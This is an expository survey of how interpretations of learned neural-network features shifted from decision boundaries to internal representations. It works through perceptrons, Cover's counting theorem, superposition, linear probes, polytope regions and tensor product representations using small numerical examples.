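# How interpretations of learned features in neural networks have changed: probes, representations and world models

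## Activations, features and the planes that divide them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A training procedure uses examples to set the weights, the adjustable numbers that control the network's behaviour, so no programmer decides what the numbers in the middle layers mean. Researchers have described those middle numbers in two main ways. The boundary view is that a network learns where to draw the lines that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs of dogs and photographs of wolves. The representation view is that it learns internal patterns that encode facts about the things the data describes, such as where a city is. The boundary view developed alongside the first trainable machines of the 1950s and 1960s. The representation view became prominent in the 1980s and now shapes much of the research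 on language models, networks that predict the next word of a text. Both views remain in use, and much of the evidence for the representation view comes from probing, a method that itself draws boundaries.

### Layers and activations

A layer is a set of simple units working side by side. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes the result through a non-linear function, most often one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Without the non-linear function, each output of a stack of layers would be just a weighted sum of the original inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. During training, backpropagation calculates how the error in the output would change if each weight rose slightly, and the program then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error.

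A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A layer of 4,000 units produces 4,000 numbers, which specify a point in a 4,000-dimensional activation space. Similar inputs often produce nearby points, and a consistent change to the input may move the point in a consistent direction. The course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) justify studying one layer at a time on the grounds that, in a network that runs strictly from input to output, each layer is a bottleneck that fully determines everything after it. Whatever the final answer depends on must therefore be present in some form in the layer's activation.

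Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation for each one. Every layer takes this running activation as input and adds its own result to it. Researchers call the running activation the residual stream, and when they refer to a language model's activation for "Paris" at some layer, they usually mean the residual stream at that token and layer.

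### One unit and its hyperplane

The smallest piece of this machinery is a linear unit. It has one weight for each number in its input, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias to get a score, w·x + b. A classifier built from one such unit outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative.

With two inputs, weights w = (1, 2) and bias b = −4, the score is x₁ + 2x₂ − 4, and a positive score means yes. The point (3, 1) scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the answer is yes, while (1, 1) scores 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so the answer is no. The boundary between the two answers is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, where the score is zero. It runs through (4, 0) and (0, 2). With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in two. Two classes of points are linearly separable if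 a single hyperplane can put them on opposite sides.

The weights also form an arrow at right angles to the boundary. Moving a point along the arrow changes its score in proportion to the distance moved, but moving it parallel to the boundary does not change the score. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) both score 1. A linear unit therefore keeps only a point's position along the arrow's direction. Taking only the sign of the score also discards the point's distance from the boundary.

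Networks with many classes compute one such score per class and choose the highest. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, scores 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon and 0.4 for white wolf. The boundary between any two classes is the set of points where their scores tie. The difference of two weighted sums is another weighted sum, so this boundary is also a hyperplane.

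### From the perceptron to image classifiers

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, the ancestor of these classifiers, as a theory of memory. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes two rival accounts of how a brain might store what it has sensed. In the first, the brain keeps coded images, and someone who knew the code could rebuild the original stimulus from them. In the second, it keeps no images and retains only new connections, so the information amounts to "a preference for a particular response". Rosenblatt favored the second account. The debate over whether networks store content or only sort their inputs therefore dates back to the first trainable networks.

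Rosenblatt's hypothetical machine had a retina of sensory points, connected largely at random to association units. An association unit fired if its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory ones reached a threshold. These units drove response units that suppressed one another, so that only one stayed active. Reinforcement strengthened the active association units, which made the same response more likely the next time a similar stimulus appeared. Rosenblatt (1962) still insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", but the wider field adopted it as a device for recognising patterns.

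The perceptron's best-known critics, Minsky and Papert (1969), analyzed it in *Perceptrons* as a decision rule. A perceptron applies many small yes-or-no tests to a figure, gives each test a weight, adds up the weights of the tests that come out true, and accepts the figure if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert looked for tasks that no choice of weights could solve. One is deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece when each test covers only a small patch of it. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. For the perceptron to classify the first three figures correctly, the original's total must be below the threshold, and each change alone must raise the total above it. Because no patch reaches both ends, making both changes adds both amounts, and the total rises higher still.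 The perceptron therefore accepts a figure that is in two pieces.

This is a limit on the tests, and no learning rule for the weights can remove it. Minsky and Papert granted that adjusting weights works well when the tests suit the task. They objected to the hope that a random collection of tests would suit any task, and they doubted that the information in such machines was spread throughout the network. When a perceptron succeeded, they suspected that some small part of it was responsible for the success.

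Minsky and Papert's judgment of networks with more layers was less rigorous. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, traces the phrase in that title to their 1969 text and calls the judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is a strong charge against something they labelled intuitive. Lehigh University's library exhibition text, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, gives the usual history, in which their critique, especially of the perceptron's failure on the "exclusive or" function, made neural networks unpopular for a time. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword*, thinks readers should ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that later network research still lacked, rather than whether the book killed the research.

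A network with hidden layers can learn its own coding of the input, which the perceptron could not do with its fixed tests. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams observed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter from 1986, that a network without hidden units has "no internal representation" and must use whatever coding the outside world provides. In LeCun and colleagues' geometric description, hidden layers distort the input space until the categories become linearly separable at the last layer. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have hardly a pixel in common, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against the same background may look almost identical. No hyperplane in the space of raw pixels could sort such images properly, but one can do so after enough layers have distorted that space. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, with about a million images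 in 1,000 classes, a deep network of this type almost halved the error rate of its best rivals.

The boundary view explains this success without assuming that the network represents much about dogs. According to LeCun and colleagues, higher layers amplify information that distinguishes the classes and suppress the rest, including pose and background. On this account, a hidden layer prepares the input for the final division into classes, and there is no particular reason for it to keep information that the division doesn't need.

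### Distributed representations and word vectors

The other tradition took its modern form in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which appeared in the same year as the chapter on hidden units and shared two of its authors. It contrasted local and distributed representations. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities, so a single active unit marks only a "microfeature" of the item.

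Such a network was attractive because it generalises without extra machinery. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the link from the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions stays attached to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues noted that giving items patterns at right angles to one another would prevent all interference between them, but would also prevent this generalisation.

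They also showed that the two options Rosenblatt had posed, storage in connections and recoverable content, are compatible. In their account, an inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network. Only the connection strengths persist, much as Rosenblatt had wanted, but they can rebuild the whole pattern from a fragment. Such a network is harder to understand, because no single unit need mean anything by itself. Bau notes that some individual units do seem to encode a recognisable concept but many do not, and so recommends studying the whole activation space and looking for features among its directions.

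The most famous examples come from static word embeddings, which assign every word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, learned such vectors from about a billion words of news with Skip-gram, a model trained to predict the words near a given word. In one version of the training, the model only has to distinguish a word that really occurred nearby from words drawn at random. It takes the dot product of two vectors as a score and turns that score into a probability. The resulting vectors had more structure than this simple task seems to require. Subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a result closest to the vector for Paris, although the training included no labels for capitals. *Efficient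 Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) cites what became the standard example, in which King minus Man plus Woman lands nearest to Queen.

Grouping by category would be unsurprising, since country names occur in similar sentences. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) distinguishes this clustering from a further finding, that a relation between pairs of words corresponds to a roughly constant step through the space. The regularity is loose. Mikolov and colleagues' best 300-dimensional model solved 61% of the analogies in their main test. On a separate test with phrases, accuracy was 66% after training on 6 billion words and 72% after about 33 billion. Their scoring also excluded the question's own words from the search, so a correct answer of Paris means that Paris was the nearest of the remaining words, though the result of the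 arithmetic may have been closer to an excluded word.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) explains why the King and Queen sum works and why it is only approximate. It derives the sum from the statistics of which words appear together, with error terms. These depend on how nearly the pair "man, queen" can stand in for the pair "king, woman" and on how strongly the words within each pair depend on one another. In the paper's worked example, the total error is smallest for "queen". The arithmetic therefore reflects a regularity in text. Text has such regularities partly because the world does, and researchers still disagree about how much credit a network deserves for picking up the world's regularities through text.

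### One activation, two descriptions

The difference between the views is easiest to see when both are applied to the same numbers. A hypothetical network takes the name of a European city and outputs "west" or "east". Its last hidden layer has two units, and its output unit is the one from the worked example, with weights (1, 2) and bias −4. The activations below are invented, but the last column gives the cities' real longitudes in degrees east, with negative values for west.

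| City | Activation | Score | Answer | 6 + 15 × score | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | (1, 1) | −1 | west | −9 | −9.1 |
| Paris | (2.75, 0.5) | −0.25 | west | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| Berlin | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | east | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| Warsaw | (3, 1) | 1 | east | 21 | 21.0 |

On the boundary view, the activation for Warsaw is a point on the eastern side of a line, which is all the task requires. On the representation view, the same activation encodes Warsaw's longitude as a distance along the direction (1, 2). These descriptions are not equivalent, because if Lisbon and Paris exchanged activations, every answer would still be right but the longitudes encoded for those two cities would be wrong.

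Both descriptions use the same weighted sum, with a threshold for the sorting and without one for the longitude. Researchers usually find longitude in a real network with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to the network's activations after training. With two units, the probe has three adjustable numbers, two weights and a bias, so a close match on four cities would prove very little. Even a match on thousands of cities would not show whether the network's later computation used anything but the sum's sign.

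No single paper moved researchers from boundaries to representations. Rosenblatt described both views in 1958, and the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues uses both within a few pages. It describes images in terms of separable classes and words in terms of learned semantic features. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, treats learning representations from data as the essence of deep learning. Thinking in boundaries still makes sense for tasks such as checking a spam filter.

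The meaning of "feature" has changed. For Minsky and Papert a feature was a simple test applied to the input, and in older applied work it was a measurement that an engineer designed by hand. Now it usually means a property of the input, or of the world behind it, that a network's activations encode. Some researchers reserve the word for properties that correspond to a direction in activation space. Their definition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is the claim that networks encode features as directions. A representation is an activation, or part of one, taken together with what it stands for. A world model is an internal state that corresponds as a whole to the state of the process behind the data, as when a network that reads only the moves of a board game keeps track of where the pieces are. Stricter definitions add conditions, for instance that the network must use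 this state to produce its output.

The toy network above represents longitude by the loosest of these standards, even though its only task was to output "west" or "east". What evidence would show that a network stores a fact about the world rather than just sorting its inputs?

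## What geometry says about separating, storing and reading a feature

The simplest evidence for a feature is a hyperplane that separates the activations for western cities from those for eastern cities. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a hyperplane could also separate the same activations if the labels were meaningless. We can calculate this exactly by counting the labelings that a hyperplane can separate.

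### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

There are 2ᴾ ways to label P points "yes" or "no". Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a hyperplane can separate, and researchers now know the result as Cover's theorem, after the paper he published in 1965. For P points in N dimensions, and hyperplanes that pass through the origin, the count is

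C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P−1 choose i), with i running from 0 to N−1,

where "P−1 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i things out of P−1. A bias behaves like one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. N is therefore the number of adjustable numbers in the classifier, which is three for a unit with two inputs and a bias. The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. For points in a plane and a unit with a bias, this amounts to saying that no three points lie on one line.

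Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a separable labelling of the old points has a separating hyperplane that passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise, all its separating hyperplanes put the new point on the same side, and the labelling extends to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(P, N−1) labellings double. Hence C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), and repeating this step yields the sum above.

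For the four corners of a square, with two inputs and a bias, N is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. Of the 14, two give every corner the same label, eight single out one corner, and four separate two adjacent corners from the other two. The two labellings that cannot be separated put the ends of one diagonal in one class and the ends of the other diagonal in the other. One is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and the other is its reverse. If both ends of a diagonal are on one side of a line, so is the diagonal's midpoint. The square's diagonals share a midpoint, so no line can put them on opposite sides.

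In the toy network of the previous section, no three of the four cities' activations lie on one line, so a line can separate them correctly for 14 of the 16 properties anyone might look for, including ones unrelated to geography. When there are no more points than adjustable numbers, the proportion is 100%, because the sum then includes every term and comes to 2ᴾ. A layer of 4,000 units with a bias gives a classifier 4,001 adjustable numbers. If 4,001 activations are in general position, some hyperplane separates them perfectly even when a coin toss decides each label, so perfect separation of the examples used to fit the classifier is not evidence that the layer represents the property.

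The proportion of labellings that a hyperplane can separate falls as examples are added. With three adjustable numbers, it can separate half of all labellings of six points but only 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten. The share is always half when there are two points per adjustable number, a ratio Cover proposed as the natural capacity of a linear unit. Beyond that ratio, the share drops abruptly in high dimensions. A classifier with 4,001 adjustable numbers can separate half of all labellings of 8,002 points, but with a tenth more points the share is less than one in a trillion. A perfect fit to that many examples therefore shows that the labels are related to how the activations are arranged.

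Real data often occupy fewer dimensions than the space that contains them. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points drawn from an arbitrary set are usually not in general position, which makes the number of separable labellings smaller and harder to determine. For example, only 8 of the 16 labellings of four points on a line are separable. In such cases Cover's formula gives an upper limit, so a successful separation is somewhat more informative than the formula implies.

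Fitting the training points also may not determine the class of a new point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training points puts it in one class while another puts it in the other. If three corners of the square are the training points, all eight of their labellings are separable, and in six of them the fourth corner could be put in either class. For randomly labelled points in many dimensions, Cover's result implies that a new point is almost certainly ambiguous up to two training examples per dimension. The probability is still about a third at four examples per dimension and a ninth at ten. Cover noted that his analysis ignored the tendency of real categories to bunch together, which makes prediction easier. Accuracy on fresh examples is therefore much better evidence than accuracy on the examples used for fitting.

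Cover applied the count to any fixed list of measurements of the input, not just the raw inputs, so a flat boundary in the space of measurements could be a curve or a sphere in the space of inputs. Adding the product x₁x₂ to the square's two coordinates as a third measurement raises N to 4 and makes all 16 labellings separable without any learning. For instance, the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is positive at exactly the two corners where XOR is true. A hidden layer is also a list of measurements, and a wide one may make classes separable just by being wide, so researchers compare trained networks with random feature maps, which are layers with untrained weights.

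### An activation as a sum of directions

The linear representation hypothesis is a much stronger claim than separability. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, for example 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it is not. No network enters into the definition, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. The hypothesis then takes the form

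activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where z₁ is the strength of the first feature in the text and a₁ is a fixed direction in activation space that belongs to that feature. The formula, unlike separability, determines the whole activation, so two texts with the same feature strengths must produce exactly the same point.

If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, each feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and the features do not interfere with one another. Language seems to involve far more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so one feature's presence changes the reading of another.

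Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. The obvious way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. The last column shows the readings after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

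| Strengths of A, B, C | Activation | Readings | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes all the interference. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, in a post for the AI company Conjecture, credit Elhage and colleagues with this explanation of how a network can tolerate overlapping directions. With two features active at full strength, both readings are half what they should be. When a weak feature is active alongside a strong one, the weak feature's reading is zero, as B's is in the third row. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of the features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning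 that only a few of the possible features are active in any one text.

### Storing a feature and reading it

The second row of the table also shows that a network can store features linearly without a linear probe being able to read them. Suppose that strengths are never negative and that at most two features are active at once. The three arrows divide the plane into three wedges, and every activation lies in one wedge or on its edge. A decoder could recover every strength exactly by finding the wedge, which identifies the features that may be active, and then solving two equations for their strengths. A linear probe cannot do this because it computes a single weighted sum. For that sum to measure A and be unaffected by B and C, the probe's direction would have to be at right angles to both of their arrows, and in a plane only an arrow of length zero is at right angles to two different directions.

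Garg and colleagues accordingly split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a sum of strengths times directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that for each feature there is a linear probe, a list of weights b, whose dot product with the activation comes close to that feature's strength. If both hold, the reading for feature i is

z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ).

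The term bᵢ·aᵢ should be close to 1, and all the other dot products, which measure interference, should be small. This condition relates each probe to the other features' stored directions, but it does not directly constrain the angle between two stored directions or between two probes.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy", and we can add simple numbers to their example. Suppose the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. Both features can be read exactly, but the probe for "cat" points in a different direction from the one that stores it.

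The two properties justify different experiments. Linear representation justifies steering, which moves an activation along a chosen direction. Adding (1, 0) in the example raises the strength of "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Linear accessibility justifies probing. It also means that a unit in the next layer can pick out the feature directly, because the unit first takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Someone who confused the two properties and steered along the probe (1, −1) would raise "cat" by 2 and lower "happy" by 1.

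A readable feature may also have no stored direction. Suppose a layer responds to a quantity z with the activation (z, z²). The probe (1, 0) reads z perfectly, but adding (1, 0) to the activation for z = 1 moves it from (1, 1) to (2, 1), a point the layer never produces. The activations lie on a curve, and steering in a straight line moves them off it, even though the probe is perfect. Garg and colleagues leave open the general question of when features stored non-linearly remain linearly readable.

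Garg and colleagues prove that reading features with linear probes can take more dimensions than reading them with a non-linear decoder. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once and d the number of dimensions. If the decoder may be non-linear, a d proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, by a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For linear probes to keep every reading within a fixed error, d must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k), and a d proportional to k² log m is enough. The number of dimensions required therefore grows roughly with the square of k for linear probes, compared with roughly in proportion to k for non-linear decoders.

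The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, which in high dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular to each other. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features disturb a reading by less than ε, even if all the disturbances have the same sign. With a million features, at most ten of them active, and an allowed error of one half, this construction needs about 22,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of features adds only about 1,100 dimensions, whereas doubling the number that may be active raises the total to about 88,000. That many dimensions guarantees the allowed error even for the worst combination of features, and a network that only had to handle likely combinations might need far fewer.

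For the lower limit, Garg and colleagues arrange the dot products of every probe with every stored direction in a square table. The diagonal entries must be near 1 and the others small. Because the vectors have d dimensions, the table's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a fairly large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large subset of the features, then use a result from graph theory to show that if d is too small, some probe has an overlap above ε/k in absolute value with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text in which those k features are active shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

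In the three-feature example, a probe needs fewer dimensions to tell whether a feature is present than to read its strength. With strengths of 0 or 1 and at most two features active, a threshold of 0.25 on the reading for A always gives the right answer, although the reading itself may be off by half. Garg and colleagues show that at scale, detecting every feature takes nearly as many dimensions as reading every feature's strength. Their lower limit on dimensions has the same form when features are simply on or off and the probe is a hyperplane that separates on from off, even if the probe also has a bias and a ReLU.

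In the same paper, Garg and colleagues warn against interpreting angles too freely. They construct cases in which a feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its stored direction, while the stored directions of different features nearly coincide, as do their probes. All the features can still be read. These arrangements require long vectors and disappear if every stored direction and probe has a length close to 1. Unless the lengths have been checked, a small angle between two probes is weak evidence that a network treats two features as related.

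### Regions instead of directions

The formula for linear representation describes a single layer, but a direction's effect on the network's output also depends on the later layers, which are not linear. Black and colleagues propose describing a network by the regions into which its units divide activation space, an approach they call the polytope lens. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube.

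A ReLU unit is on where its score is positive and off elsewhere, and a hyperplane separates the two sides. A layer's hyperplanes divide the space into regions. Within a region no unit switches on or off, so the layer computes a single set of weighted sums plus constants. Later layers divide the space further, and their boundaries bend where they meet those of earlier layers. Black and colleagues label each region with a spline code, a list of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The codes of two regions that share a boundary differ in only one entry, so the regions usually transform activations similarly.

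A small network that solves XOR shows why the regions matter. Its first hidden unit outputs x₁ + x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The second does the same with x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output is the first unit minus twice the second, which gives 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 at the other two. Between the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, only the first unit is on, and the output equals x₁ + x₂. Beyond the second line, both are on, and the output equals 2 − x₁ − x₂. The hidden layer has folded the square along a diagonal, which lets one hyperplane separate the two classes when none could in the input space, but also makes a step along the direction (1, 1) raise the output in one region and lower it in the next.

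Black and colleagues tested the approach on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model. When they grouped spline codes by similarity, examples with similar meanings ended up together. In InceptionV1, boundaries were also packed more densely between the activations of images from different classes than between those of images from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and more robust in higher layers. They largely failed to confirm another prediction, that stretching an activation away from the origin would change the network's answer where boundaries were dense. Most boundaries lay in a shell close to the origin, but many changes of answer happened far outside it, where boundaries were sparse.

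Their experiments also support the directions they set out to question. Using a standard method for breaking data into additive parts, they found directions in both networks that mostly kept one meaning across many regions. They say they are unsure whether the regional description is worth the added complexity, since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units and nobody has found a way to break the description into separate features. The division into regions is a mathematical fact for networks built from ReLU layers. Whether researchers need to account for it depends on how much a feature's effect varies between regions, and these experiments suggest that some directions vary little. A stored direction can therefore be trusted only within a certain range, which the linear formula does not specify.

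### Order and structure

A different objection is that addition ignores order. If a network stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 by adding a direction for each number, it stores 2, 7, 1 as the same point. It could use a separate direction for each combination of number and position, but then nothing would connect the direction for "7 in third place" to the one for "7 in second place". For sentences, the number of combinations would also be enormous.

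In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations, a systematic way to build the combined directions. Each item of content (a filler) and each position (a role) has a vector. The tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector is the table made by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The sum of these tables represents the sequence, so 2, 1, 7 becomes f₂⊗r₁ + f₁⊗r₂ + f₇⊗r₃, where f₂ is the vector for the number 2, r₁ is the vector for first place, and ⊗ is the tensor product.

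Suppose, for a shorter sequence, that the filler for 2 is (1, 0) and the filler for 7 is (0, 1), while the role for first place is (1, 0) and the role for second place is (1, 1). The sequence 2, 7 then gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 7, 2 gives one with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the table preserves the order. The dot product of each row with (1, −1) recovers the filler in first place, because (1, −1) gives 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. For the sequence 2, 7 the results are 1 and 0, which make up the filler for 2. This operation, called unbinding, is a linear probe that follows from the way the information is stored, and it uses the same numbers and reasoning as the probe for "cat" above.

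Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, based an experiment on this observation. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. They then fitted an encoder that forms the tensor product sum for a sequence and applies one linear map to approximate the network's hidden state. The approximation explained about 94% of the variance in the hidden states, averaged over six networks. When it replaced the real state, the network's outputs were correct 99.97% of the time.

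They calculated the weights of linear probes from each fitted encoder, without training any probes. The calculation approximately reverses the encoder's linear map, unbinds the role of interest and compares the result with each filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one set of probe weights. Zhang and McCoy did the same for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They used the activations of several language models and embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The GRU and the LSTM in the table below are two types of recurrent network.

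| Network and target | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma, subject of the sentence | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ModernBERT, subject of the sentence | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Simple recurrent network, third token when copying | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| LSTM, fifth token when copying | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GRU, first token when reversing | 58.7% | 57.3% |

The constructed probes mostly do nearly as well as the trained ones, and they tend to do badly where trained probes do badly. They still depend on labels, because the encoder learned from thousands of examples in which Zhang and McCoy had specified every filler and role by hand. Part of the fitting has therefore moved from the probe to the encoder. Notably, one encoder with one shared set of filler vectors yields the probes for all positions, whereas separately trained probes could succeed without having anything in common.

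The same structure explains the word arithmetic of the previous section. If two sequences differ only in their second item, subtracting one sequence's vector from the other's cancels everything except that difference. Any other pair with the same change gives the same result. In the recurrent networks, this arithmetic gave the right sequence 99.2% of the time, even though Zhang and McCoy kept the sequences in the question among the candidate answers, which Mikolov and colleagues did not.

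Tensor products are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, since the representation is still a sum with one direction for each pair of filler and role. They add a claim about how those directions relate to one another. The evidence for that claim comes from sequences and sentences with a fixed, known structure. In the three language models, the encoder explained between 64% and 74% of the variance at the sentence's final full stop, a looser fit than in the small networks. Free text has no fixed list of roles, and Zhang and McCoy leave more variable structures to future work.

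Their trained GRU stored information that a linear probe could only partly recover. The GRU reversed every test sequence correctly, and the part that writes the output starts from the final hidden state, so that state must carry the first token. A trained linear probe recovered that token in only 58.7% of cases, against 5% for guessing. The network still reversed 99.96% of the sequences correctly when given the encoder's imitation of the state. A mediocre probe score is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

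## Linear probes and the controls that a probe result needs

A high probe score can mislead as easily as a low one, for reasons that depend on how researchers fit and test the probe. They freeze the network's weights and run it on inputs whose properties they already know, such as sentences about cities with known longitudes. They save the activation at one layer and one token, often the last token of the name or sentence. They label each activation with the known property, fit a weighted sum of the activation's values to predict that label on most of the data, and test it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the property becomes easy to read.

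### Fitting and testing a probe

For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns the score for an activation h into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

so a score of 1, like Warsaw's in the toy network of the opening section, becomes a 73% chance of "east", and Lisbon's −1 becomes 27%. Fitting means finding the weights w and bias b that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. With many classes, the probe converts the classes' scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

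For a numerical property, the usual probe is a ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the true value for example i and α sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers report R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always guesses the average, and negative for anything worse.

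Suppose a layer has only one unit, which outputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four training cities. Their longitudes, measured from the average, are −21, −9, 11 and 19 degrees. The best weight is Σhy / (Σh² + α), which is 100 / (10 + α). With a penalty of α = 1, the weight is about 9.1. Two held-out cities have outputs of −1.5 and 0.5 and true longitudes of −12 and 8 on the same scale. The probe predicts −13.6 and 4.5, for an R² of 0.93, slightly better than the 0.91 it would get with no penalty.

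Now suppose the unit's outputs were all ten times smaller. They would carry the same information, and a probe without a penalty would make its weight ten times larger and score 0.91 again. With α = 1, the penalty keeps the weight small and R² drops to 0.15. A poor score may come from a badly chosen penalty, so researchers try several values of α on data separate from the final test data.

Researchers should also choose the layer using data separate from the test data, because the layer that scores best on the test data may just be the luckiest of many. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which studies networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses one set of recordings to choose the penalty and the layer and another to report the score. It counts a feature as encoded only if the probe passes a threshold fixed in advance and beats,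 by a fixed margin, probes fitted to shuffled values and to random numbers.

### From separable classes to represented properties

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented the linear probe as a general tool for looking inside image classifiers. They wanted to explain why deeper layers are better for classifying an image even though no layer can add information about it that was missing from the layer below. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, which the total amount of information does not capture.

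Their probes predicted the same classes as the network. In ResNet-50, which classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a probe on the input had an error rate of 99%. The error rate fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Training directly rewards separable classes only at the last layer, so the improvement across earlier layers is a by-product of training.

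Alain and Bengio also used probes to find faults in networks. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures each layer without affecting the network.

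This fits the boundary view. The labels were the network's own classes, and the result at each layer measured how separable the layer made them. But Alain and Bengio pointed out that the labels could be anything, so a probe could test any part of a network for information about any chosen factor. Language researchers were already fitting probes for properties such as tense or part of speech, which never appear as labels in a language model's training. Success was therefore more surprising there, and researchers increasingly took it as evidence that the network had inferred the property and represented it.

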